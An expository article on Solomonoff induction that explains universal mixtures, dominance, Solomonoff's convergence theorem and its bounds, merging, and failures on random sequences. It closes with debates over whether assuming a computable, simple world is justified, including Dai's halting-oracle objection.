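# Universal prediction and the assumption that the world is computable and simple

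## Predicting a sequence by averaging over programs

Solomonoff induction, also known as universal prediction, is a mathematical method for forecasting a sequence from an unknown source. It treats every computer program as a candidate explanation and gives shorter programs more initial weight. It then shifts weight toward the programs that forecast the data well, and predicts with the weighted average of them all. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but its proponents value it as an ideal of inductive reasoning that practical methods can approach. The usual case for it rests on the assumption that a short program computes the probabilities by which the source behaves.

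Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher, first set the idea down in a report of November 1960. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, relate that he wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning that avoided the shortcomings of the inductive logic developed by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose courses he had attended in Chicago. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, then proposed four models of prediction and admitted that he had few rigorous results about them. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, supplied the rigorous framework around 1970, though he built it to study complexity and randomness, not to answer Solomonoff. In 1978 Solomonoff used Levin's work to prove the convergence theorem that is the method's main justification. Marcus Hutter has since extended the theory to other measures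 of error and to agents that act. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, hold that the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference is arguably solved, but Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that a true universal prediction method cannot exist.

### The task and its vocabulary

An observer sees bits one at a time and, before each bit arrives, states a probability that it will be 1. This task is broad, since bits can encode text, images or weather records, and Rathmanner and Hutter argue that other inductive problems reduce to it. For instance, sorting pictures into categories becomes predicting the next label in a long sequence of pictures and labels.

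A forecaster who assigns probabilities to the next bit after every possible past also fixes a probability for every finite sequence, namely the product of the probabilities forecast for its bits. These probabilities form a *measure*, an assignment $\mu$ that gives the empty sequence probability 1 and satisfies $\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)=\mu(x)$ for every finite sequence $x$. A measure in turn determines forecasts, since the probability of bit $b$ after $x$ is $\mu(b\mid x)=\mu(xb)/\mu(x)$. The simplest example is the uniform measure, which gives each sequence of $n$ bits probability $2^{-n}$. Its forecast for each bit is always 1/2, so a forecaster who starts from it never learns anything.

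A measure $\mu$ is *computable* if some program, given a sequence $x$ and a desired precision, returns $\mu(x)$ to that precision. For example, the measure for a coin that lands 1 with probability 2/3 is computable, because the probability of any sequence of tosses is a product of thirds and two-thirds. A computable process can be random, since the program computes the probabilities, not the outcomes. Gács and Vitányi describe a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. Its measure is also computable. The best possible forecaster predicts the even-numbered bits with certainty and assigns probability 1/2 to each possible value of the odd-numbered bits.

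The theory also needs two weaker notions. A *semimeasure* is like a measure except that the continuations of a sequence may have less total probability than the sequence itself: $\nu(x0)+\nu(x1)\le\nu(x)$. For example, suppose a source at each step prints 1 with probability 1/2, prints 0 with probability 1/4, and otherwise stops permanently. The two continuations of any sequence then have only three quarters of its probability. A function is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approximate it from below ever more closely, possibly with no way to tell how close the approximation is. An example is the probability that a given machine, reading coin tosses as its input, will ever print a 1. One can run the machine on all inputs in parallel and, whenever another input leads to a 1, add that input's probability to a running total. The total rises toward the right value, but one generally can't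 rule out that some slow input has yet to contribute.

Scoring the forecasts takes three more terms. *Log loss* is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the bit that occurred. A forecaster who said 1/2 loses 1 bit, one who said 1/8 loses 3, and one who was certain and right loses nothing. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total log loss of a measure on a sequence $x$ is just $-\log_2\mu(x)$. *Regret* is one predictor's total loss minus another's on the same data. On the sequence 11, a forecaster who always says 1/2 loses 2 bits and one who always gives 1 a probability of 2/3 loses about 1.17, so the former has a regret of 0.83 bits relative to the latter; on 00 the regret would be negative. *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) is an average rather than a score on one sequence. It is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one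 measure when another generates the data:

$$D_n(\mu\,\|\,\xi)=\mathbf{E}_\mu\!\left[\log_2\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right]$$

$x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ bits, and the average is over sequences that $\mu$ generates. By this measure, treating the 2/3 coin as fair loses about 0.08 bits per toss, or roughly 8 bits over a hundred tosses.

### Mixtures, and how their weights move

Suppose an observer has a list of hypotheses, finite or countably infinite, each of them a measure or semimeasure $\nu$. A *Bayesian mixture* assigns each a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and averages:

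$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$$

The observer then predicts with $\xi(b\mid x)=\xi(xb)/\xi(x)$. This is equivalent to averaging the hypotheses' forecasts using weights that are updated after each bit. To update them, the observer multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to that bit, then divides by the probability the mixture gave to it, which keeps the total weight unchanged.

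Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses an example that can be worked by hand. A coin lands 1 with probability 2/3 under hypothesis A and 1/3 under hypothesis B. An observer who knows nothing else gives each hypothesis weight 1/2. The first three bits are 1, 1, 0.

| Bit observed | Mixture's probability for 1 beforehand | Weight of A afterwards | Weight of B afterwards |
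|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 5/9 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 0 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the second row, for example, A's weight times its forecast is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and B's is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Dividing each by their sum, 5/9, gives new weights of 4/5 and 1/5. The 0 then returns the weights to 2/3 and 1/3, so the mixture again gives a probability of 5/9 that the next bit, the fourth, is 1.

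Almost everything that anyone has proved in favour of mixtures starts from one inequality. The terms of the sum are never negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(x)\;\ge\; w(\nu)\,\nu(x)\qquad\text{for every sequence } x \text{ and every component } \nu$$

This property is called *dominance*. It holds for every sequence, even one that is improbable under all the hypotheses. Under log loss, it caps the mixture's regret relative to $\nu$ at $-\log_2 w(\nu)$ bits. In the coin example, the mixture gave the sequence 110 probability 1/9 and hypothesis A gave it 4/27, so the regret was about 0.42 bits, below the cap of 1 bit. If A had started with a weight of one in a thousand, the cap would have been about 10 bits. Because the cap grows only logarithmically as the prior weight shrinks, it makes sense to spread weight over a very long list of hypotheses.

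### The universal distribution

Solomonoff considered a mixture of all computable measures. No program can list exactly these measures, so Levin widened the class to all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which a program can list. The wider class still contains every computable measure.

Infinitely many hypotheses cannot all have equal weight, so some must get more than others. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, motivates the choice of weights with two old maxims. Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations calls for every weight to be positive, and Ockham's preference for simple explanations calls for larger weights on simple hypotheses. The exact definition of "simple" uses a fixed universal machine, which can imitate any other machine after reading a description of it. The *complexity* $K(x)$ of a finite sequence $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest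 program that makes the universal machine print $x$ and halt. A million 1s have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a complexity of about a million or more, because no program much shorter than the list itself will print them. Similarly, $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$, or that approximates it from below if $\nu$ is only lower semicomputable.

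The universal distribution, in its first form, gives each hypothesis the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$:

$$\xi_U(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Each additional bit of a program halves its weight. The weights add up to no more than 1 because, by convention, no valid program is the beginning of another, so the machine can always detect where a program ends. If one writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Under the convention, no two programs can come up in the same series of tosses, so their probabilities cannot total more than 1.

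The coin tosses lead to the other form, which is Solomonoff's own in a version that Levin cleaned up. Take a machine that reads input bits one by one, writes output bits as it goes, and can never erase what it has written (a monotone machine). Let the machine be universal, and supply its input by tossing a fair coin for ever. Then $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

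The sum is over the minimal programs $p$ for $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$. A program is minimal for $x$ if it makes the machine $U$ write an output that begins with $x$, and no shorter prefix of the program does.

A toy machine, far from universal, illustrates how this works. If its first input bit is 0, it prints 1s forever. If its input begins with 10, it copies the remaining input to the output. If its input begins with 11, it prints nothing. With coin tosses as input, the output begins with 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and with 0 with probability 1/8. The machine prints nothing with the remaining probability of 1/4, so the distribution is a semimeasure. After one 1 the probability of another is 9/10, and after two it is 17/18. After a single 0 only the copying rule remains possible, and the probability of a 1 is 1/2 from then on. The preference for regular sequences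 comes from the machine rather than the coin, because the machine needs one input bit to print endless 1s and would need endless input bits to copy them. As Hutter remarks, a uniform distribution placed directly on the data makes learning impossible, but learning is possible when the same distribution is passed through a universal machine.

The toy distribution is also plainly a mixture: half a share of "all 1s" plus a quarter share of the uniform measure. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, show that this is general. Every productive input to the universal machine consists of a codeword $c_i$ that selects some machine $T_i$, followed by the input that $T_i$ goes on to read. Grouping the inputs by codeword gives

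$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-\ell(c_i)}\,\lambda_{T_i}(x)$$

where $\lambda_{T_i}(x)$ is the probability that $T_i$, reading coin tosses, produces an output that begins with $x$. Every lower semicomputable semimeasure arises in this way from some machine, apart from a technicality about the empty sequence. So $M$ is already a weighted average over Levin's whole class. The leftover coin tosses account for whatever randomness a hypothesis contains, which is how deterministic programs come to cover random processes.

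The two forms, $M(x)$ and $\xi_U(x)$, agree to within positive constant factors that do not depend on $x$. Wood and colleagues prove the stronger result that the set of random-input distributions of universal machines is exactly the set of mixtures with lower semicomputable weightings. The agreement does not extend to the weights of individual hypotheses. In the random-input form, every code that describes a hypothesis adds to its weight, not only the shortest, and *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that these weights, unlike $2^{-K(\nu)}$, can change by more than a constant factor when the universal machine changes. Constant factors can also be large. If translating programs from one universal machine to another takes a 100-bit translator, the two machines may assign the same sequence probabilities that differ by a factor of around $2^{100}$.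 Hutter accepts that predictions for sequences shorter than such a translator can be arbitrary.

### Realizability

The mixture can be applied to any sequence, whatever process generated it. Most theorems about its accuracy assume *realizability*, which means that a measure $\mu$, called the *true process*, generates the data and is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with $w(\mu)>0$. In the two-coin example, this assumption holds if the coin lands 1 with probability 2/3 or 1/3. If the coin is fair, the assumption fails and the model is *misspecified*, since none of its hypotheses is the true process.

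For the universal distribution, realizability means that $\mu$ is computable. The observer need not know $\mu$, the bits need not be independent, and the source may change over time, as long as a program computes the probabilities, including any changes. Sterkenburg stresses that computability is still an inductive assumption like any other, and that it restricts what the world can be like, however wide the class of computable distributions is. A coin whose chance of landing 1 is an uncomputable number violates this assumption, even if its tosses look no different from those of an ordinary coin.

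Membership in the class guarantees only that $\mu$ has positive weight. The bound on the mixture's loss depends on the size of that weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and so on how simple $\mu$ is. Consider a process that prints a fixed table of a million patternless bits and then 0s forever. It is computable, and even deterministic, but any program for it has to contain the table, so $K(\mu)$ is about a million. Since the log loss of $\mu$ itself is zero, dominance guarantees only that the mixture's total log loss is at most about a million bits. A forecaster who assigns probability 1/2 to every bit loses exactly a million bits on the table, so until the table ends the guarantee is no better than what coin-tossing achieves. The bound on total expected error in Solomonoff's 1978 theorem also grows in proportion to $K(\mu)$.

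Computability is also a yes-or-no property that doesn't depend on the choice of universal machine, whereas simplicity comes in degrees and does depend on it. For any computable $\mu$, we can design one universal machine on which $\mu$ has a program of a few bits, and another on which its shortest program is as long as we like.

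## What follows if the true process is computable

If a computable measure $\mu$ generates the data, Solomonoff's 1978 theorem gives a bound, proportional to $K(\mu)$, on the total error of the universal distribution's forecasts over an infinite sequence. The short proof combines dominance, the product rule for probabilities and an inequality between two measures of error. Only the dominance step requires realizability.

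### The convergence theorem

Since $\mu$ is one of the hypotheses and has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, dominance caps the mixture's regret relative to it at $K(\mu)$ bits on every sequence:

$$\log_2\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi_U(x_{1:n})}\;\le\;K(\mu)$$

The log-likelihood ratio between $\mu$ and $\xi_U$ never exceeds $K(\mu)$, so its average under $\mu$, the KL divergence $D_n(\mu\,\|\,\xi_U)$, is at most $K(\mu)$ bits for every $n$. This step uses the assumption that $\mu$ is in the class, while the rest of the proof would work for any process. If the mixture has no term for $\mu$, the argument puts no limit on how large the divergence can grow.

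The product rule spreads this total over time. It turns the logarithm of the ratio into a sum with one term per bit. Write $x_{<t}$ for the bits before bit $t$, and $d_t$ for the expected extra log loss on bit $t$ given those bits:

$$d_t=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}}\mu(b\mid x_{<t})\,\log_2\frac{\mu(b\mid x_{<t})}{\xi_U(b\mid x_{<t})},\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}_\mu[d_t]=D_n(\mu\,\|\,\xi_U)\le K(\mu)$$

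The mixture's total expected extra log loss over the whole future is therefore at most $K(\mu)$ bits. If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, for example, the mixture cannot lose an expected extra tenth of a bit at every step for more than a thousand steps.

It remains to turn log loss into a distance between probabilities. Let the true probability of a 1 be $p$ and the forecast $q$. The expected extra log loss $d$ then satisfies

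$$(p-q)^2\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,d$$

For instance, someone who forecasts 1/2 for the coin that lands 1 with probability 2/3 has a squared error of 1/36, or 0.0278. The extra log loss is 0.0817 bits, so the right-hand side comes to 0.0283. The inequality also covers semimeasures, because missing probability only increases the log loss. Applying it to every bit and adding up gives Solomonoff's theorem:

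$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\xi_U(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)\;\approx\;0.35\,K(\mu)$$

Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, gives the same constant for $M$, plus a term that does not depend on $\mu$ and accounts for the constant factor between $M$ and $\xi_U$. The preliminary version, *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (2003), gives the same result. Since the expected total error is finite, the total error is finite with $\mu$-probability 1. The individual errors therefore tend to 0, which means the forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

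The bound also limits the number of large errors. Let $c$ be its right-hand side. As Hutter points out, the expected number of steps at which the forecast differs from the true probability by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $c/\varepsilon^2$, and the probability that there are more than $c/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ such steps is below $\delta$. For a source with $K(\mu)=100$, $c$ is about 35, so the expected number of errors larger than 0.1 is at most about 3,500 over the whole future.

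The theorem does not determine when the wrong predictions happen. A short program can print 0s for $10^{1000}$ steps and then switch to 1s, and a predictor that has come to expect 0s will miss the change. For a similar reason, Hutter rejects a textbook's claim that the expected squared error shrinks faster than $1/t$. Errors that equal $1/\sqrt{t}$ when $t$ is a perfect cube, and 0 otherwise, have a finite sum but exceed $1/t$ infinitely often.

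### A short program and a long one

The guarantee is easier to picture when the source is deterministic, such as a 100-bit program that prints the sequence. Coin tosses fed to the universal machine as input spell out this program with probability $2^{-100}$, so $M$ gives every initial stretch of the sequence at least that much probability. Its total log loss therefore never exceeds 100 bits. Each time $M$ gives the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less, its loss grows by at least 1 bit, so this can happen at most 100 times in the infinite sequence. Leike (2016) uses the same argument in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* to count mistakes. In this example, a forecaster who always predicts the bit to which $M$ gives more probability is wrong at most 100 times.

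Dividing the budget by smaller losses gives the corresponding limits for stricter standards.

| Probability that $M$ gave to the bit that occurred | Most times this can happen, 100-bit program | Most times this can happen, million-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or less | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.9 or less | 657 | about 6.6 million |
| 0.99 or less | 6,896 | about 69 million |

For an observer who sees one bit a day, 100 wrong forecasts would fill a little over three months, and a million would fill more than 2,700 years. If the data run to a million bits or fewer, the guarantee for the million-bit program is useless, because every forecast could be wrong without violating it. When the program consists mostly of a patternless table, $M$ does lose close to a million bits. With other long programs, $M$ may do far better, since a shorter program may forecast the same bits almost as well.

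Computability alone thus guarantees good forecasts only eventually. To guarantee them within a given stretch of data, one must also assume that the program is short compared with that stretch.

By the same arithmetic, the choice of universal machine seems less of a problem than it did in terms of probabilities. If a 100-bit program can translate between two machines, switching between them adds at most 100 bits to the total log loss, and so at most 100 to the limit on the number of mistakes. That hardly matters to an observer with a billion bits of data.

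### Forecasts of the whole future

Solomonoff's theorem concerns one bit at a time. An observer may also want to know how likely it is that the next thousand bits are all 1s, or that no 0 will ever appear again, and accurate predictions of single bits do not guarantee accurate answers to such questions. For example, Laplace's rule, an old formula for estimating probabilities, gives another 1 the probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$ after $n$ 1s in a row. If the source prints only 1s forever, then after a thousand of them the rule gives the next 1 a probability of 1001/1002, which is nearly right. But it gives a further thousand 1s a probability of only about 1/2, and an endless run of 1s a probability of 0, however many have already appeared.

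In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins found a condition that excludes this kind of failure. By definition, $\xi$ *merges* with $\mu$ if the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, given the data so far, tends to 0 with $\mu$-probability 1. This covers all events that concern the sequence, including those that depend on its whole infinite future. They proved that merging occurs whenever $\mu$ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to $\xi$, which means that every event with probability 0 under $\xi$ also has probability 0 under $\mu$. Informally, the forecaster has not ruled out in advance anything that might happen.

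Realizability guarantees this condition. Dominance carries over from finite sequences to all events, so $\xi(A)\ge w(\mu)\,\mu(A)$, and $\mu(A)$ must be 0 whenever $\xi(A)$ is 0. Leike illustrates the result with the statement that all ravens are black, which no finite number of observations can verify. If the true process never produces a raven of another colour, a mixture containing that process assigns the statement a probability that tends to 1. Sterkenburg uses the Blackwell-Dubins theorem to derive the convergence of single-bit forecasts in one line, but this derivation gives no rate of convergence, which still requires the KL argument.

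The theorem is about measures, but $M$ is only a semimeasure. Leike defines $M$ over finite and infinite sequences together, so that the missing probability is the probability that the output stops. If the true process never stops, merging drives this probability to 0 along with the other mistaken forecasts.

Absolute continuity is also necessary for merging, provided that $\xi$ gives positive probability to every finite sequence that $\mu$ can produce. Leike credits this converse to the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. If an event $A$ has probability 0 under $\xi$, its probability stays 0 whatever data $\mu$ produces. Under $\mu$, the probability of $A$ given the data tends to 1 on almost every sequence for which $A$ is true. Merging requires the difference between these two probabilities to tend to 0, so $A$ must have probability 0 under $\mu$ too, as absolute continuity requires.

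So merging can happen even when $\mu$ is not one of the hypotheses and dominance fails. In an example from Leike, the forecaster always gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1, while the source prints 1 with probability 2/3 until its first 0 and then behaves as a fair coin. Each 1 in the opening run multiplies the ratio of the true probability to the forecaster's by 4/3, so no constant can satisfy dominance. But a 0 eventually appears with probability 1, on average at the third bit, and the forecasts are exactly right from then on. The expected extra log loss is about a quarter of a bit in total.

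The converse also implies that no forecaster merges with every coin. Under a coin with bias $\theta$, the frequency of 1s tends to $\theta$ with probability 1. These events are mutually exclusive for different values of $\theta$, so a forecaster can give positive probability to at most countably many of them. Merging is therefore more demanding than convergence of single-bit forecasts, which Laplace's rule achieves for every coin, including coins with an uncomputable bias.

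### Mistakes and other losses

Log loss and squared error grade the probabilities themselves, but an observer may care only about what follows from acting on them. The simplest case is a forecaster who has to name the next bit and loses 1 for each mistake. Let $E_n^{\xi}$ be the expected number of mistakes in the first $n$ bits for someone who names the more probable bit according to the mixture, and $E_n^{\mu}$ the number for someone who does the same with the true probabilities. Hutter proved a bound which, in the form that Leike reports and with $K(\mu)$ in place of the divergence, becomes

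$$\sqrt{E_n^{\xi}}-\sqrt{E_n^{\mu}}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\ln 2\;K(\mu)}$$

For a deterministic source $E_n^{\mu}$ is 0, and with a 100-bit program the bound is 139 mistakes, compared with 100 from the direct count. If the source is instead so noisy that even a forecaster who knows $\mu$ is wrong a third of the time, that forecaster makes about 333,000 mistakes over a million bits, and the mixture makes at most about 13,700 more.

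That figure is usually far too pessimistic. The two forecasters name different bits only when the mixture's probability falls on the wrong side of 1/2. If the true probabilities always stay well away from 1/2, each such disagreement adds at least a fixed amount to the divergence, whose total is limited. Leike proves that when they stay at least $\varepsilon$ away, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most the divergence, measured with natural logarithms, divided by $\varepsilon$. If the noisy source gives the likelier bit a probability of 2/3 every time, $\varepsilon$ is 1/6 and the expected number of extra mistakes over the entire future is at most 416. Counting mistakes also misses some errors in the probabilities. A forecaster who believes that a coin lands 1 a quarter of the time names the same bits, and so makes the same mistakes, as one who knows that it does so a third of the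 time.

More generally, let the observer choose any action and suffer a loss between 0 and $L$ that depends on the action and the next bit. The choice might be whether to carry an umbrella, and the bit whether it rains. Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, study an observer who always picks the action with the lowest expected loss according to the mixture. They credit the basic bound on the expected regret to Neri Merhav and Meir Feder, and its application to countably many hypotheses to Hutter. With the divergence limited to $K(\mu)$ bits, it implies that, over $T$ steps, the expected regret per step relative to someone who knows $\mu$ is at most

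$$L\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2\;K(\mu)}{2T}}$$

For $L=1$ and a million steps, this is about 0.006 if $K(\mu)$ is 100 and 0.59, more than half the largest possible loss, if $K(\mu)$ is a million.

A low average loss does not exclude rare large losses, so Frey and colleagues also prove a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. It shrinks at the same rate in $T$ but contains a factor of $1/\sqrt{\delta}$. In the 100-bit case, the loss per step is at most about 0.17 with 99 per cent probability, some thirty times the bound on the average. The paper also shows that no bound of this form can have a much better dependence on $\delta$ without further assumptions. However, the forecasting distribution in its counterexample need not dominate $\mu$, so a sharper guarantee for universal mixtures remains possible.

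### Rare events and exceptional sequences

The forecasts converge in the sense that their difference from the true probabilities tends to 0. Their ratio to the true probabilities need not tend to 1, which matters to anyone with a lot at stake on an unlikely outcome. Hutter gives an example with two hypotheses. Bit $t$ is a 1 with probability $\tfrac12 t^{-3}$ under the true hypothesis and $\tfrac12 t^{-2}$ under the other. With probability about 0.45, the true process never produces a 1. The observer then sees only 0s, which fit both hypotheses well, so neither hypothesis's weight tends to 0. If the two start with equal weights, the mixture overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor of roughly $0.44\,t$, or about 440 at the thousandth bit. For the bits that actually occur, the ratio does converge to 1.

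Convergence with probability 1 also allows exceptions. A fair coin could land 0 forever, and $M$'s probability for a 1 would then tend to 0 instead of the true 1/2. This is hard to count as a fault, since any sensible predictor would do the same. A more serious worry is that convergence might fail on a sequence that looks just like typical output of $\mu$.

Per Martin-Löf made "typical" precise in 1966. He defined a sequence as random with respect to $\mu$ if it passes every randomness test that a program can carry out, in a suitably defined sense. In Levin's equivalent definition, a sequence is random if there is a constant $c$ such that $M(x_{1:n})\le c\,\mu(x_{1:n})$ for all $n$. This means that $M$'s total log loss is never more than a fixed number of bits below $\mu$'s. A sequence that $\mu$ generates is random in this sense with probability 1.

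A standard textbook contained a purported proof that $M$ converges on all of these sequences. Hutter found the proof incomplete and showed that dominance alone is not enough to prove convergence. His counterexample is a mixture of two coins, which land 1 with probability 1/4 and 3/4, applied to the sequence 010101... Neither coin ever gains a lasting advantage, and with equal prior weights the mixture's probability for a 1 alternates forever between 1/2 and 3/8. The sequence counts as random if these two hypotheses are the only tests allowed. But a program can detect the alternation, so the sequence is not random in Martin-Löf's sense, and the example did not settle the question for $M$.

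Hutter and the mathematician Andrei Muchnik disproved the textbook's claim by showing that there is a universal mixture, and a sequence random with respect to the fair coin, on which the mixture's forecasts do not converge to 1/2. Tor Lattimore and Hutter later showed that every universal mixture fails on some random sequence of the fair coin, so choosing better weights does not avoid the problem. In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Saarinen (2025) extends Hutter and Muchnik's result from the fair coin to every computable measure whose forecasts all stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

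Saarinen's proof builds a sequence one bit at a time, starting from the empty sequence. Each step appends a 0 if $M$'s probability for the lengthened sequence would then be no greater than $\mu$'s, and a 1 otherwise. $M$'s probability never exceeds $\mu$'s along this sequence. If it is no greater than $\mu$'s before a step, then $M$'s probabilities for the two continuations add up to no more than $\mu$'s do, so if $M$'s is greater for a 0, it must be smaller for a 1. The sequence is therefore random by Levin's definition, with $c=1$. The harder part is to construct a universal mixture whose forecasts keep straying from $\mu$'s along such a sequence.

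According to Sterkenburg, for any two universal predictors there are sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree.

These failures should not matter in practice to anyone who accepts realizability. The sequences on which convergence fails have total probability 0 under $\mu$. Dominance still holds on them, so $M$'s total log loss exceeds $\mu$'s by at most $K(\mu)$ bits plus a constant. $M$'s forecasts keep deviating from $\mu$'s forever, but on a random sequence the resulting gains and losses in log loss nearly cancel.

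## Reasons to believe or doubt that the world is computable and simple

The guarantees so far assume that a program computes the true probabilities. For the guarantees to be useful soon, that program must also be short. Each assumption needs its own justification.

### Computable nature and computable procedures

Rathmanner and Hutter defend the assumption that the world is computable by appealing to the Church-Turing thesis, which they say implies that the computable measures include practically every conceivable natural environment. They argue that a system with clear rules is usually computable, and that the laws of physics are precise rules even where they involve chance. They expect infinite quantities to be a problem mainly in pure mathematics, since they take the physical universe to be finite.

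This argument conflates two theses. The original, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in the 1930s, is that a Turing machine (an idealised simple computer) can work out anything a person could work out by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Hardly anyone disputes this. The *physical* Church-Turing thesis is that a program can reproduce the behaviour of any physical process, or at least its probabilities. It doesn't follow from the original thesis, because an electron need not behave according to any procedure that a person could carry out. A law can also be precise without being computable. For example, "At step $n$, print 1 if the $n$th program eventually halts, and 0 if it runs forever" is a precise rule, but Turing proved that no program can follow it.

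Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who quipped in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature did not share statisticians' computability restrictions. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Sterkenburg argues similarly, at more length, that computability concerns what we can calculate, and he sees little reason to treat it as a constraint on the world. In his view, decades of debate about computability in nature have produced no support for doing so. His 2026 chapter is milder and calls the claim that the physical world is computable hard to evaluate.

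The best evidence for the physical thesis is probably the success of simulation. Physicists compute orbits, spectra and collisions as precisely as their resources allow, and no experiment has found a process that clearly cannot be simulated this way. But success at any finite precision does not establish realizability, because for any finite record there is a program that prints it, if only by storing it as a table. Realizability requires a single program that gives the right probabilities for the whole infinite sequence.

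A system with a simple law of motion can still produce an uncomputable sequence. Suppose the system's state is a number between 0 and 1. Each step outputs 0 if the number is below one half and 1 otherwise, then doubles the number and drops the whole-number part. The outputs are the binary digits of the starting number. A program can reproduce any finite number of outputs by storing that many digits, but if the starting number is uncomputable, no program can produce the entire sequence. Nearly all starting numbers are uncomputable, because there are only countably many programs and uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1. The same holds for the constants of physics, such as the ratio of two particles' masses, if they are real numbers with infinitely many digits.

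However, if chance picks the starting point uniformly, the reports behave exactly like tosses of a fair coin, and the uniform measure that describes them is computable. The individual sequence is uncomputable, but realizability doesn't require it to be computable. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that computable numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number, so a program can always use a value for a constant that no measurement made so far could distinguish from the true one. No finite measurement could settle whether nature contains infinitely precise quantities at all. The success of simulation therefore supports the claim that programs can approximate nature closely. It gives much weaker support to the claim that one program has the probabilities exactly right, which is what realizability requires.

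### The halting-oracle objection

Some critics object less to assuming that the world is computable than to assuming it with certainty, as one does by using the universal distribution. In *is induction unformalizable?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2005) imagines aliens who tell humanity that some physical laws are uncomputable. They offer to sell sealed boxes that work as *halting oracles*, devices that correctly answer whether any given program ever halts. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can and find no errors. Many people want to buy a box, but the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. It reasons with the universal distribution, which gives halting oracles probability zero, so it attributes the sample's perfect record to luck.

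Dai objects that no evidence could ever change the guardian's mind. Conditioning on data multiplies a hypothesis's weight by some factor, so a weight of zero stays zero. Most people would give the aliens' claim a tiny probability and let the tests raise it. Dai concludes that the universal distribution does not fully capture our intuitive notion of induction.

The guardian in the story is somewhat unfair to the theory, though. One commenter on Dai's later list of puzzles, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, replied that the universal distribution assigns probabilities to observations, not to statements about what a device really is. Every finite sequence of observations has positive probability, so no test result can contradict the distribution. The guardian could also explain the box's success without appealing to luck. The scientists can sometimes confirm that a program halts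 by running it, but no finite wait proves that a program never halts. A computable box could therefore pass every test the scientists have time for by running each program for some enormous number of steps before answering "never", and the mixture includes a hypothesis for such a box. Another commenter observed that a program can also treat the box's answers as correct when making forecasts, which lets the mixture benefit from a genuine oracle.

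Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave a more general answer in a mailing-list thread that Dai (2009) started with *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. He argued that the universal distribution is meant to beat any computable probability distribution that someone could put over the universe, including those of people who reason about uncomputable things, rather than to assume that the universe is computable. If a scientist believes in the oracle but makes forecasts by a computable procedure, those forecasts are in effect one more component of the mixture.

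Dai agreed that a computable human being could not beat the universal distribution at prediction, and that believing in uncomputable physics would not help. But he wondered about people who connect an oracle to their own thinking and so stop being computable. He also described a bet whose terms no program can work out. Let BB(n), a "busy beaver" number, be the largest number of steps that any machine with n internal states can take before it halts. Suppose someone thinks that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). They can see that the bet is attractive without computing either number.

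The oracle story is therefore a weak criticism of the universal distribution's forecasts. It is a stronger criticism of the distribution as an account of what to believe about the world, since a reasonable person could surely come to suspect that the box is genuine. Yudkowsky's answer doesn't address this stronger criticism or support realizability. It replaces an assumption about the world with one about rival forecasters. Sterkenburg recommends the same move, and finds computability much more natural as a limit on our methods than on nature.

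### Why a larger class does not help

An obvious remedy is to include uncomputable hypotheses. Dai considered basing the distribution on machines with a halting oracle. These machines cannot solve their own halting problem, and the new distribution would give probability zero to any device that could. He then tried weighting objects by the length of their shortest description in the language of set theory, which can describe far more than programs can compute. This distribution excludes a device that decides the truth of every statement of set theory. In his later list, Dai traces the failure to the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently rich formal language can define truth for its own statements.

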